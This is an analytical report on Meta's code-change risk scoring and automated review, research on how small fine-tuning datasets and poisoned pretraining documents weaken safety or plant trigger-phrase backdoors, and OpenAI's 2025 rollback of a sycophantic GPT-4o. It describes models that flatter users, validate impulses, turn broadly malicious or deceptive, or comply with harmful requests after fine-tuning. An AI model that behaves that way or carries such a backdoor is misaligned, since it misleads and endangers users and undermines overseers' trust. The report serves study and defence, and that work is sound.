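The best model caught about 80 incidents in the riskiest 5% of diffs, compared with 57 for the regression. In the riskiest 50%, the gap was only about 12 incidents, so a model that reads the code helps most when a team can examine few diffs. In a second part of Meta, with 160 incidents, the same model caught 21.9% of them at the 5% level, compared with 11.9% for the regression used there.

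Both of the newer language models could read code, but without fine-tuning on past incidents they did worse than the regression. Kurup and colleagues saw a similar result at Prime Video, where Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model they did not fine-tune, reached an F1 score of only 0.261 when asked to judge commits directly.

Most flagged diffs are harmless even with the best model. The riskiest 5% contained about 9,050 diffs, or roughly 113 for every incident. This many false alarms may be tolerable if a flag only adds a second reader or a short delay, but permanently blocking every flagged diff would be hard to justify. Almost three-quarters of the incidents came from diffs outside the riskiest 5%.

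The table doesn't include a ranking by length alone, which would have been the most useful comparison for judging the size rule. Abreu and colleagues also don't report how well the models ranked diffs of the same length. The language model takes the whole diff as input and may have learned that long diffs are riskier, so some of its success could come from diff length.

In an August 2025 account, Meta counted 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing tests and reviewers. During a major partner event in 2024, engineers shipped more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would previously have blocked, and the company described the impact on production as minimal.

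### A trial of an extra reviewer

Holding diffs back during a freeze delays them but doesn't necessarily improve their review. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct use of the score. For five weeks, they randomly assigned each diff in the riskiest 5% to ordinary review or a new procedure. The trial covered 15,794 diffs, of which 7,813 were assigned to the new procedure.

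Under that procedure, Meta's software assigned an additional reviewer, chosen partly for recent work on the same files. It warned authors who tried to ship the diff without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer, but they could dismiss the warning by giving a reason. Authors could also clear the risk flag by adding a plan for safely switching the change off if it went wrong.

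| Measure | Difference from ordinary review |
|---|---|
| Comments | +6.18% |
| Long comments (at least 200 characters) | +9% |
| Number of people commenting | +5.63% |
| Versions of the diff | +4.89% |
| Reviewers' active viewing time | +0.97% |
| Diffs abandoned | +13.09% |
| Diffs whose final version fell below the risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Time from publication to completion | +0.45% |

These differences are relative. If authors normally abandon 10% of such diffs, for example, a 13.09% increase would raise that to about 11.3%. All the differences in the table were statistically significant, but the number of formal rejections did not change significantly. Paraspatki and colleagues suggest that comments led authors to withdraw changes before anyone rejected them.

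Because Meta assigned the diffs at random, the new procedure very likely caused these differences. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations between size and comments in studies of pull requests. It shows that a company can direct more discussion to diffs it considers risky without slowing them much.

Reviewers' active viewing time rose by less than 1%, a surprisingly small increase given that every diff in the new procedure had an additional reviewer assigned. Some of the added reviewers may have barely looked, or other reviewers may have left the work to them. The trial didn't test the warning and the added reviewer separately, so the extra comments may also have come from people responding to the warning.

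The choice of reviewer may matter more. Some engineers complained that the software picked people who lacked the relevant context, so the researchers built a new recommender that gave more weight to experience with the files and past collaboration with the author. In a second randomized trial, on 5,372 diffs in the riskiest 2.5%, the new recommender increased active viewing time by 10.79% compared with the old one. The total number of comments and the final risk scores didn't change significantly. The increase in viewing time was barely statistically significant and was one of a dozen measures, so it needs confirmation.

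All of these outcomes are proxies, since neither trial measured whether incidents fell. A trial of this size might not have been able to detect a drop anyway. If the riskiest 5% still caused incidents at the rate in the 2023 test data, each half of the first trial would have had about 70 incidents, and even a drop of a quarter could easily have been due to chance.

The trial also excluded configuration diffs, which change settings instead of program code. Meta says configuration changes are another large source of incidents, after code changes, and that its models for predicting their risk are at an earlier stage. The trial therefore did not test edits to a single setting, which are among the cases where a rule based on size is most likely to fail.

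### How authors can lower a score

The drop in final risk scores is especially hard to interpret because diff authors can see what raises them. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) shows an example of the warning. It advises the author to write a fuller test plan and have two reviewers approve the diff. It also recommends smaller incremental changes, because the diff is longer than at least 80% of others.

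This is sensible advice, but following it may lower the score more than the risk. An author who splits one long diff into three could get three lower scores for code that does the same thing once all three parts have shipped. The language model also reads the test plan, so describing the tests in more detail might lower the score even if the author runs no more of them. The increase in abandoned diffs may not show reduced risk either, since an author who splits a diff may abandon the original.

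There is no direct evidence that Meta's engineers do this to get around the system, but the trial's results would look much the same whether authors had made their diffs safer or had learned what lowers the model's risk scores. Meta could distinguish the two by checking whether diffs with a given score cause as many incidents now as they did before authors could see the scores. It could also score related diffs together, so that splitting a change would not affect its score.

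Liu and colleagues also tried to direct reviewers' attention within a diff. Their method highlights the blocks of changed code to which the model gave the most weight. When it highlighted two blocks, in 53.85% of cases at least one contained a line that had caused the outage. Reviewers would have had to read 26.28% of the changed lines. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 26 diffs. Of 55 responses from engineers, 48 were negative. Some complained of highlights on test files, automatically generated code and routine patterns. Highlights can also mislead because the model may have given weight to a passage that made the diff look safer.

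### How RADAR approves diffs without a human

Meta also uses the score to skip human review of diffs that appear safe. Its RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) puts each diff through several layers of checks. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* describes different routes for people and for automated tools.

Most diffs that AI tools write must pass three layers of checks. The first is a set of fixed rules that exclude, for example, open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting rules, and tools that Meta has not vetted. The Diff Risk Score comes next. RADAR counts its percentiles from the safe end, so a P20 threshold admits only the safest 20% of diffs. P20 is the usual limit for AI tools, but tools with a good safety record get P50.

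In the last layer, a language model reads the code and sorts each change into categories. Safe categories include formatting, added tests, removal of unused code, and refactoring that doesn't alter behavior. Signs of risk include possible bugs, security weaknesses, substantial structural changes, and code that would take a lot of effort to review. For a diff to be approved, the model must classify every change in it as safe with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A diff with even one sign of risk goes to a person. An approved diff then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

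Diffs written by people must meet a stricter threshold, P5 by default. A diff that passes can ship immediately, and a person reviews it afterward. Diffs that also meet further criteria need no human review.

These layers can let through a refactoring that a size rule would hold back. Suppose an AI tool simplifies the same harmless pattern in 200 files. The diff is long, but if its risk score is low enough, the language model can approve it because no edit changes behavior. If an ordinary program makes the edits by an exact rule, Meta can approve the rule once and skip both the risk score and the AI review for each resulting diff. A long refactoring that changes how parts of the system depend on each other would probably still go to a person.

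This comes closer than anything in the pull request studies to basing review on what a change does. But the language model only predicts that behavior will stay the same, and it can make the same mistake as a human reader, particularly when the effect of an edit depends on code outside the diff.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them into the main code. After Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, the approval rate among eligible diffs was 60.31%. The paper doesn't give the earlier rate, so the effect of relaxing the threshold is unclear. Compared with other diffs, those that RADAR reviewed had one-third the rate of reverts (changes that engineers undid) and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

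These low rates don't show that RADAR reviews code as well as people do, because it selects diffs that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In the 2023 test of the Diff Risk Score, the riskier half of the diffs contained 88.5% of incidents and the safer half contained 11.5%. Selecting only the safer half would therefore give an incident rate about one-eighth that of the riskier half, even before RADAR reviewed any code. Stricter thresholds and the exclusion of sensitive code could lower the rate much further.

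The difference between the two rates also fits this explanation. Meta trained the score to predict incidents, so selecting diffs with low scores should lower the incident rate more than the revert rate. Engineers sometimes revert diffs as a precaution or for reasons unrelated to safety.

Meta's more direct evidence on the quality of review comes from its experts, who examined every incident from diffs that RADAR had reviewed and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is reassuring, but the experts were guessing what a reviewer would have noticed, and they already knew what had gone wrong.

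A random comparison would be more convincing. Meta could send a random sample of the diffs that RADAR approves to human reviewers, without telling them the system's decision, and count the serious faults they find. Incidents would be too rare to serve as the main measure. Liu and colleagues report that ordinary diffs cause about two incidents per thousand, and one-fiftieth of that rate is about one in 25,000.

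### Showing reviewers the risk

Meta's trial left open whether reviewers find more faults when they know a change is risky. Yu and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment with Gherald, a tool that shows reviewers how experienced the author is and how often the affected files and methods (named blocks of code) have had bugs. Each participant ranked three changes to a Java library by risk, then reviewed them for faults. The researchers knew that some of the changes contained faults because the library's developers had later fixed them.

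The analysis covered 48 people, 26 with Gherald and 22 without it. Half of those with Gherald found at least one known fault, compared with 5 of the 22 without it. On average, people with Gherald found 30% of the known faults in their changes, compared with 12% for the others. They also found more faults per hour, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Unlike Meta's trial, the experiment measured whether participants found real faults, but it was much smaller. Yu and colleagues calculated that they needed 106 participants but had fewer than half that number after excluding incomplete or unreliable results. The participants were also new to the project, so they probably had more to learn from its history than its regular reviewers would.

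Participants who used Gherald also ranked the changes more accurately, but the researchers defined risk as known faults per line. In two of the five sets of changes, this definition ranked a very short change with one fault above a longer change with two. A participant who put the longer change first would have lost marks, even though that change arguably deserved more attention in total.

Gherald leaves out size because reviewers can already see it. Every change in the experiment was fairly small, and the faulty ones ranged from about 6 to 20 lines, judging by the reported fault densities. The tool's benefit therefore came from information other than line count, so this is some of the better evidence that risk information can improve review among changes of similar length.

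However, Yu and colleagues chose changes for which Gherald's risk scores matched the known density of faults, so their participants never saw a misleading warning. Meta's reviewers would see about 112 harmless diffs flagged for every one that would cause an incident. People who get that many false alarms may start to ignore them, and a single session with three changes is too short to show whether they would.

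## How few training examples can weaken a model's safety

Meta's risk score learns from records of past incidents, but the evidence on training data comes mostly from experiments. Researchers fine-tune a model on a dataset they choose and measure how its behavior changes. They can hold the dataset's size fixed and vary its content, which directly tests whether size predicts the effect on behavior. In several of these experiments, datasets of equal size had very different effects, and in one, ten examples weakened safety more than thousands did.

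### Ten harmful examples

AI companies train their chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a small amount of further training could undo this. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst grade, before and after fine-tuning.

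| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates vary because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples weakened safety nearly as much as 100 did, and cost less than $0.20. Ten examples weakened Llama-2 less, but its rate reached about 80% at 50 examples and rose no further at 100.

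Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of requests and helpful answers. Dolly has nearly 15,000 examples, about 1,500 times as many as the smallest harmful set, which has ten. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 87 for the ten harmful examples. A reviewer who judged the two datasets by size would have ranked Dolly as the greater risk.

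Reading the examples would not always have helped either. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing overtly harmful. Training on these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 0% to between 7.3% and 87.3%, depending on the length of training. The researchers also checked the examples with moderation tools, none of which flagged them.

### Harmless data and newer models

Both of those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025. They took 1,600 examples from each of five harmless datasets, so the size of the change was always the same. They counted a model's refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests it complied with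 rose by at least 10 percentage points.

In the main experiment, which covered seven of the models, training on general instruction data usually weakened refusal. Alpaca weakened it in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21, and a set of programming instructions in 15 of 21. Training on school math problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before this training, 34% to 59% after training on instruction data, and at most 1.4% after training on math or medical questions.

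The type of data is still only a rough guide to how much safety a model will lose. Training on the same math problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after training on that math dataset, whereas Cao and colleagues found none. The two experiments may have used different training lengths or other settings, but a lab that had seen only one of them would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

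In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) weakened safety with even fewer examples. After training on 100 harmless examples, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those whose training signal conflicted most or least with safety, so screening out the most suspicious examples would have made little difference.

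The training method, which a count of examples doesn't reflect, probably explains part of the gap between these results and the smaller rises in Cao and colleagues' main experiment, where they trained only a small add-on to each model, called an adapter. When they trained all the weights of two models instead, the instruction datasets raised harmful compliance to between 41% and 84%. Guo and colleagues likewise found that adapters reduced the early damage, though the protection weakened as the amount of data grew.

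Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on 14,624 harmless questions with the answers supplied in the dataset, then repeated the training on the same questions with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers reduced the model's safety much less. The questions and the fine-tuning steps were the same in both cases, so the harm came mainly from what was new to the model in the dataset's answers, even though those answers were harmless.

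Most models that researchers can train and inspect this closely are small and open, so these rates may not apply to the leading labs' best systems.

### The insecure-code experiment

Math problems and general instructions differ in topic, style and length of answer, any of which could matter. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues made a closer comparison. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security weaknesses, with no warning to the user. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praising Nazis, lying about facts and offering dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this broad harmful behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example emergent misalignment.

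To find out what caused it, they built two control datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses. One kept the user requests but replaced the insecure code with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Each control reuses one half of every original example, so all three datasets have the same number of examples.

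| Dataset | User's requests | Answers | Broad misalignment in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary programming requests | Insecure code, no warning | 20% of answers to 8 selected questions; 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance |
| Secure | The same requests | Secure code | Not found |
| Educational | Requests for insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | Not found |

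If the size of the dataset had caused the misalignment, all three datasets should have produced it. The secure control also rules out the programming requests as the cause, because that model was trained on the same requests. The educational control is more surprising, because its answers are identical to those in the harmful dataset. A reviewer whose tool displayed only the answers would see no difference between a dataset that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned and one that didn't.

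Betley and colleagues suggested that the request changes what the answer implies about the assistant. Someone who hides a weakness in another person's program is careless or malicious, while someone who writes the same code for a security class is doing what the teacher asked. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) supports this interpretation. It found that models trained on the educational dataset later wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the harmful one, so both had learned the narrow skill but differed in what else they had learned.

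The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure because the questions produced interesting answers. The 48 questions fixed in advance are the fairer test, and the rate on those was 6%. That is still serious for a model that answers questions from the public, although most of its answers were normal.

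The educational control was not entirely safe. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, with seven training runs for each control. Both controls gave close to no misaligned answers on the standard questions. When the researchers gave the questions a classroom setting like the one in the training data, the educational models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the secure-code models stayed near zero. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. So an unusual context during training may confine the bad behavior to similar contexts instead of preventing it.

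In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same contrast in eight subjects besides code, including health, law, car maintenance and math. They generated 6,000 questions in each subject, wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each version. The wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every subject, while the correct answers produced it in none. Subtle errors, which a reviewer skimming the data is more likely to miss, did slightly more harm than obvious ones.

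Other models are less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 insecure examples and compared them with versions trained on 5,400 secure ones. GPT-4o again became misaligned, scoring 23.1 percentage points higher on a test of deception. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one of the two. The first two were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters (learned numbers).

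When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all of them became misaligned. But the test included questions about human safety, so some of the misaligned answers may reflect the recklessness the models were trained on rather than a spread to new subjects. Together, the experiments show that a dataset's content can determine its effect when its size does not, but that the same content can affect one model badly and another hardly at all.

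### How the dose matters

The number of bad examples still matters. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of wrong answers. Misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) were wrong. For insecure code, it took about 75% (4,500 examples), and the effect was still mild. Below those levels, their standard test detected no misalignment.

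However, a good result on a standard test can be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and only slightly higher, 25.0%, for one trained on 90%.

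In this mixture, all the bad examples were code and all the good ones were conversation, so the format was a cue for how to behave. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, which gave no such cue. This probably explains why their models misbehaved on ordinary questions when 75% of the examples were bad, while the others appeared to behave well even at 90%. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the harmless part of a dataset looks like, as well as how large the harmful part is.

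Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, report that misalignment rises steeply when even a small share of the training data is harmful. They fine-tuned a small vision-language model on 1,500 examples. On a scale from 0 to 100, its misalignment score was 39.12 when 10% of the examples were harmful and 70.71 when all of them were. The paper gives the same 39.12, with the same margin of error, for a different experiment in which all the data was harmful and the adapter was much smaller, so one of the two results may be a copying error and the 39.12 needs checking.

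In that other experiment, the score rose from 39.12 to 71.38 as the researchers enlarged the adapter, training more parameters on the same data. The same dataset can therefore have a larger or smaller effect depending on how much of the model is trained.

The length of training matters in a similar way. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning and looked for the last one that showed no significant misalignment compared with its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o during training, but training it more gently on the same data removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

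Individual examples also have unequal effects. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the harmful examples from a dataset can lower the rate of misaligned answers by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples are removed. Two edits of the same size to the same dataset can therefore change behavior in opposite directions, even when both only delete harmful data.

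### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for someone to read at least part of them. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses far too much text for that, and much of it comes from the public web. An attacker could plant documents there that teach a model to misbehave when a particular phrase appears in its input. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models harder to attack because they train on more of it.

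In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

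For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If a lab tolerated up to 0.001% suspect text in the same 260-billion-token dataset, it could let in about 1,500 poisoned documents of the study's average length (1,680 tokens), six times the number that worked. A percentage limit allows more poisoned documents as the dataset grows, while the number an attacker needs stays about the same.

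The induced behavior was fairly harmless. The models produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behavior because they could measure it during pretraining, without any further training. In smaller experiments, they taught a model to switch from English to German and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

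The researchers also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Complying with harmful requests is closer to a real safety failure than producing gibberish, but this attack took place during fine-tuning, where an attacker has fewer opportunities to plant data than on the open web.

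Souly and colleagues did not test whether behavior planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that labs do afterward, though further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching behavior. They also did not test more complex behavior, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in particular situations, which might require more documents. The study shows that a tiny share of the data can install a simple hidden behavior, but not whether 250 documents could make a finished commercial product dangerous.

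### Why a small dataset can have a broad effect

Several explanations have some support, and they are compatible with one another. One concerns the opening words of a reply. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is a product:

P(reply) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The model becomes very likely to open with a refusal, and the rest of the reply follows from that. If a reply opens with agreement instead, safety training does little to make the model refuse later. Fine-tuning would then need to change only the first few tokens to weaken the model's safety, and almost any collection of helpful answers teaches a model to begin helpfully.

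Guo and colleagues found that starting a damaged model's reply with a fixed refusal phrase halved its compliance with harmful requests without changing the weights. This fits the idea that the model retains much of its ability to refuse. The weakness also isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppressed unsafe text almost three times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply.

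Another explanation is based on how a model represents text. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in this space, or a few. If so, a small change along one of these directions could weaken refusal on every subject at once.

Cao and colleagues used this idea to test whether harmless fine-tuning makes a model stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they built a probe, a formula that uses the model's internal numbers to score how harmful a request is. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how well it worked by dividing the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests by the typical spread of the scores.

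The amount of separation left after fine-tuning depended on where it was measured. At the end of the user's request, every fine-tuned model had between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including models that complied with most harmful requests. At the last position before the reply begins, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Models whose harmful compliance had risen more tended to keep less separation at that position (rank correlation −0.87).

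This is strong evidence that the models had not forgotten what a harmful request is. The information was still present but had less influence on how the reply began, which agrees with both the opening-words and the few-directions explanations. On harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, the weakened models kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request, so the information wasn't fully preserved everywhere. Cao and colleagues also stress that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use.

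In runs that ended with weakened refusal, about half of the separation before the reply was gone after the first 200 of 1,600 harmless examples, and harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. The requests that got through were not mainly ones the original model had scored as borderline, so testing only those would have missed many of the failures.

Guo and colleagues swapped internal states between versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning. Swaps in the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused. Cao and colleagues saw the difference emerge earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. Both findings can be true if the change starts in the middle of the model and takes effect at the end, but the exact location remains unsettled.

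Weaker refusal doesn't explain why GPT-4o started volunteering malicious opinions. To explain this, Wang and colleagues propose that models learn many kinds of character from pretraining text, including cruel and dishonest ones. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the training answers more likely. A malicious character makes thousands of bad answers more likely at once, so fine-tuning on those answers strengthens that character, including its other traits.

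To test this, the researchers used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into millions of features. One feature, named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in misaligned models made them less misaligned. These interventions are stronger evidence that the feature causes misalignment than a correlation would be. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, well before the standard test detected a problem.

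Schreiber and Goldstein's saved models complicate this account. If a model learned to write insecure code by adopting a malicious character, the two should appear together. In most of their runs, the model learned the task first and the broad misalignment became detectable later. Some misalignment may have been present earlier without reaching statistical significance, as the early rise in the toxic-persona feature suggests. In two runs, truthfulness declined before the model learned the coding task or at the same time.

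### Variation between runs and later safety training

Two training runs on identical data can give noticeably different results. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one run produced a model that fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and another produced one that fulfilled 82%. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave varying results. Among Cao and colleagues' models, changing only the seed shifted the rate of harmful compliance by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26.

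This variation matters most for small effects. A rise from 2% to 80% can't be luck, but a lab that sees a rise of 5 points after one run can't tell whether the dataset caused it. In four of Cao and colleagues' 40 model-dataset pairings, some runs counted as weakened and others didn't, so a team that trained once could have approved or rejected the same change by chance.

The experiments also mostly test models right after the harmful or careless training, whereas labs usually add safety training and tests before release. A small amount of good data can undo much of the damage. Wang and colleagues restored their misaligned GPT-4o almost completely with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with their 100 harmful ones, the rate of the most harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the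 original 1.8%.

However, later training doesn't always make a model safer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the published stages of OLMo 3, an open model. On one benchmark, the conversational version gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of requests after its first stage of fine-tuning and to 9.8% in its final form. They also made a different small model considerably safer with only 30 training prompts, but they used the same AI judge for training and testing, which may have made the improvement look larger than it was.

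Repairing a model can also leave a problem that ordinary tests miss. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conduct, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the code-like system prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, a low rate that would still add up across millions of conversations. Qi and colleagues deliberately built a more extreme case, a model whose harmfulness rate rose from 4.2% on ordinary requests to 63.3% when the request included a few secret words.

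Customers who fine-tune a company's model do so after the company's own safety work. Unless the company tests each customer's version, people may start using it before anyone has checked its safety.

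## Small updates that altered GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

AI companies usually test updates before release, but tests can miss a problem and staff can bypass them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The same year, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice had to undo changes that made its chatbot Grok post inflammatory political material. Both companies published accounts that are the best available records of how much review the changes got, although each company had an interest in making its failure look like an isolated mistake.

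### GPT-4o, April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this wasn't honest or good for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a milder example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

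The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes" to how GPT-4o responds, but OpenAI later counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, apparently including this one. Both descriptions can be right, because the company expected users to notice little difference even though engineers put a lot of work into retraining the model and built many candidate versions. OpenAI gave no figures for training examples or computing power, so it is unclear whether the edit to the model was also small.

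For each update of this kind, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among others. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

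An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share s of the total score, the frank answer leads by

0.2(1 − s) − 0.4s = 0.2 − 0.6s

The frank answer scores higher as long as s is below one-third. Suppose two changes each shift a fifth of the total weight toward what users like. Either one alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.08, so both pass when engineers test them separately. Together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04. Real training involves more signals than this, but the example shows why a team also has to test the changes together.

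OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, likewise report that the training gave too much weight to conversations users had liked. OpenAI's second account gives more causes and adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI did not publish an ablation of the separate changes, so it is unclear how much the rating signal contributed.

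### What the tests of GPT-4o found

The update went through four kinds of checks before release. One was an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
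| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert spot checks | Long hands-on sessions with the model | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |

None of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

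The good A/B result was also weaker evidence than it appeared, because the test counted thumbs-up ratings and the update had trained the model partly to earn them. Such a model should do well on the test whether its answers have become more useful or only more flattering. The expert testers were the only reviewers likely to notice the difference.

Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI was warned about GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and that, according to three employees, the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the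 formal test, but the second describes a much more specific warning.

OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. At the time, it did not treat most concerns about a model's general behavior as grounds to block a release. It used even its tests for deception and hallucination (stating false information as fact) mainly to track progress. OpenAI had some reason to launch, since testers may well find something odd about every new model, and a company that stopped each time would release very little. OpenAI has not published how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how strong the warning was.

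### The rollback and OpenAI's new rules

Users began complaining as soon as the update came out. OpenAI monitored their feedback and its internal signals, and by Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

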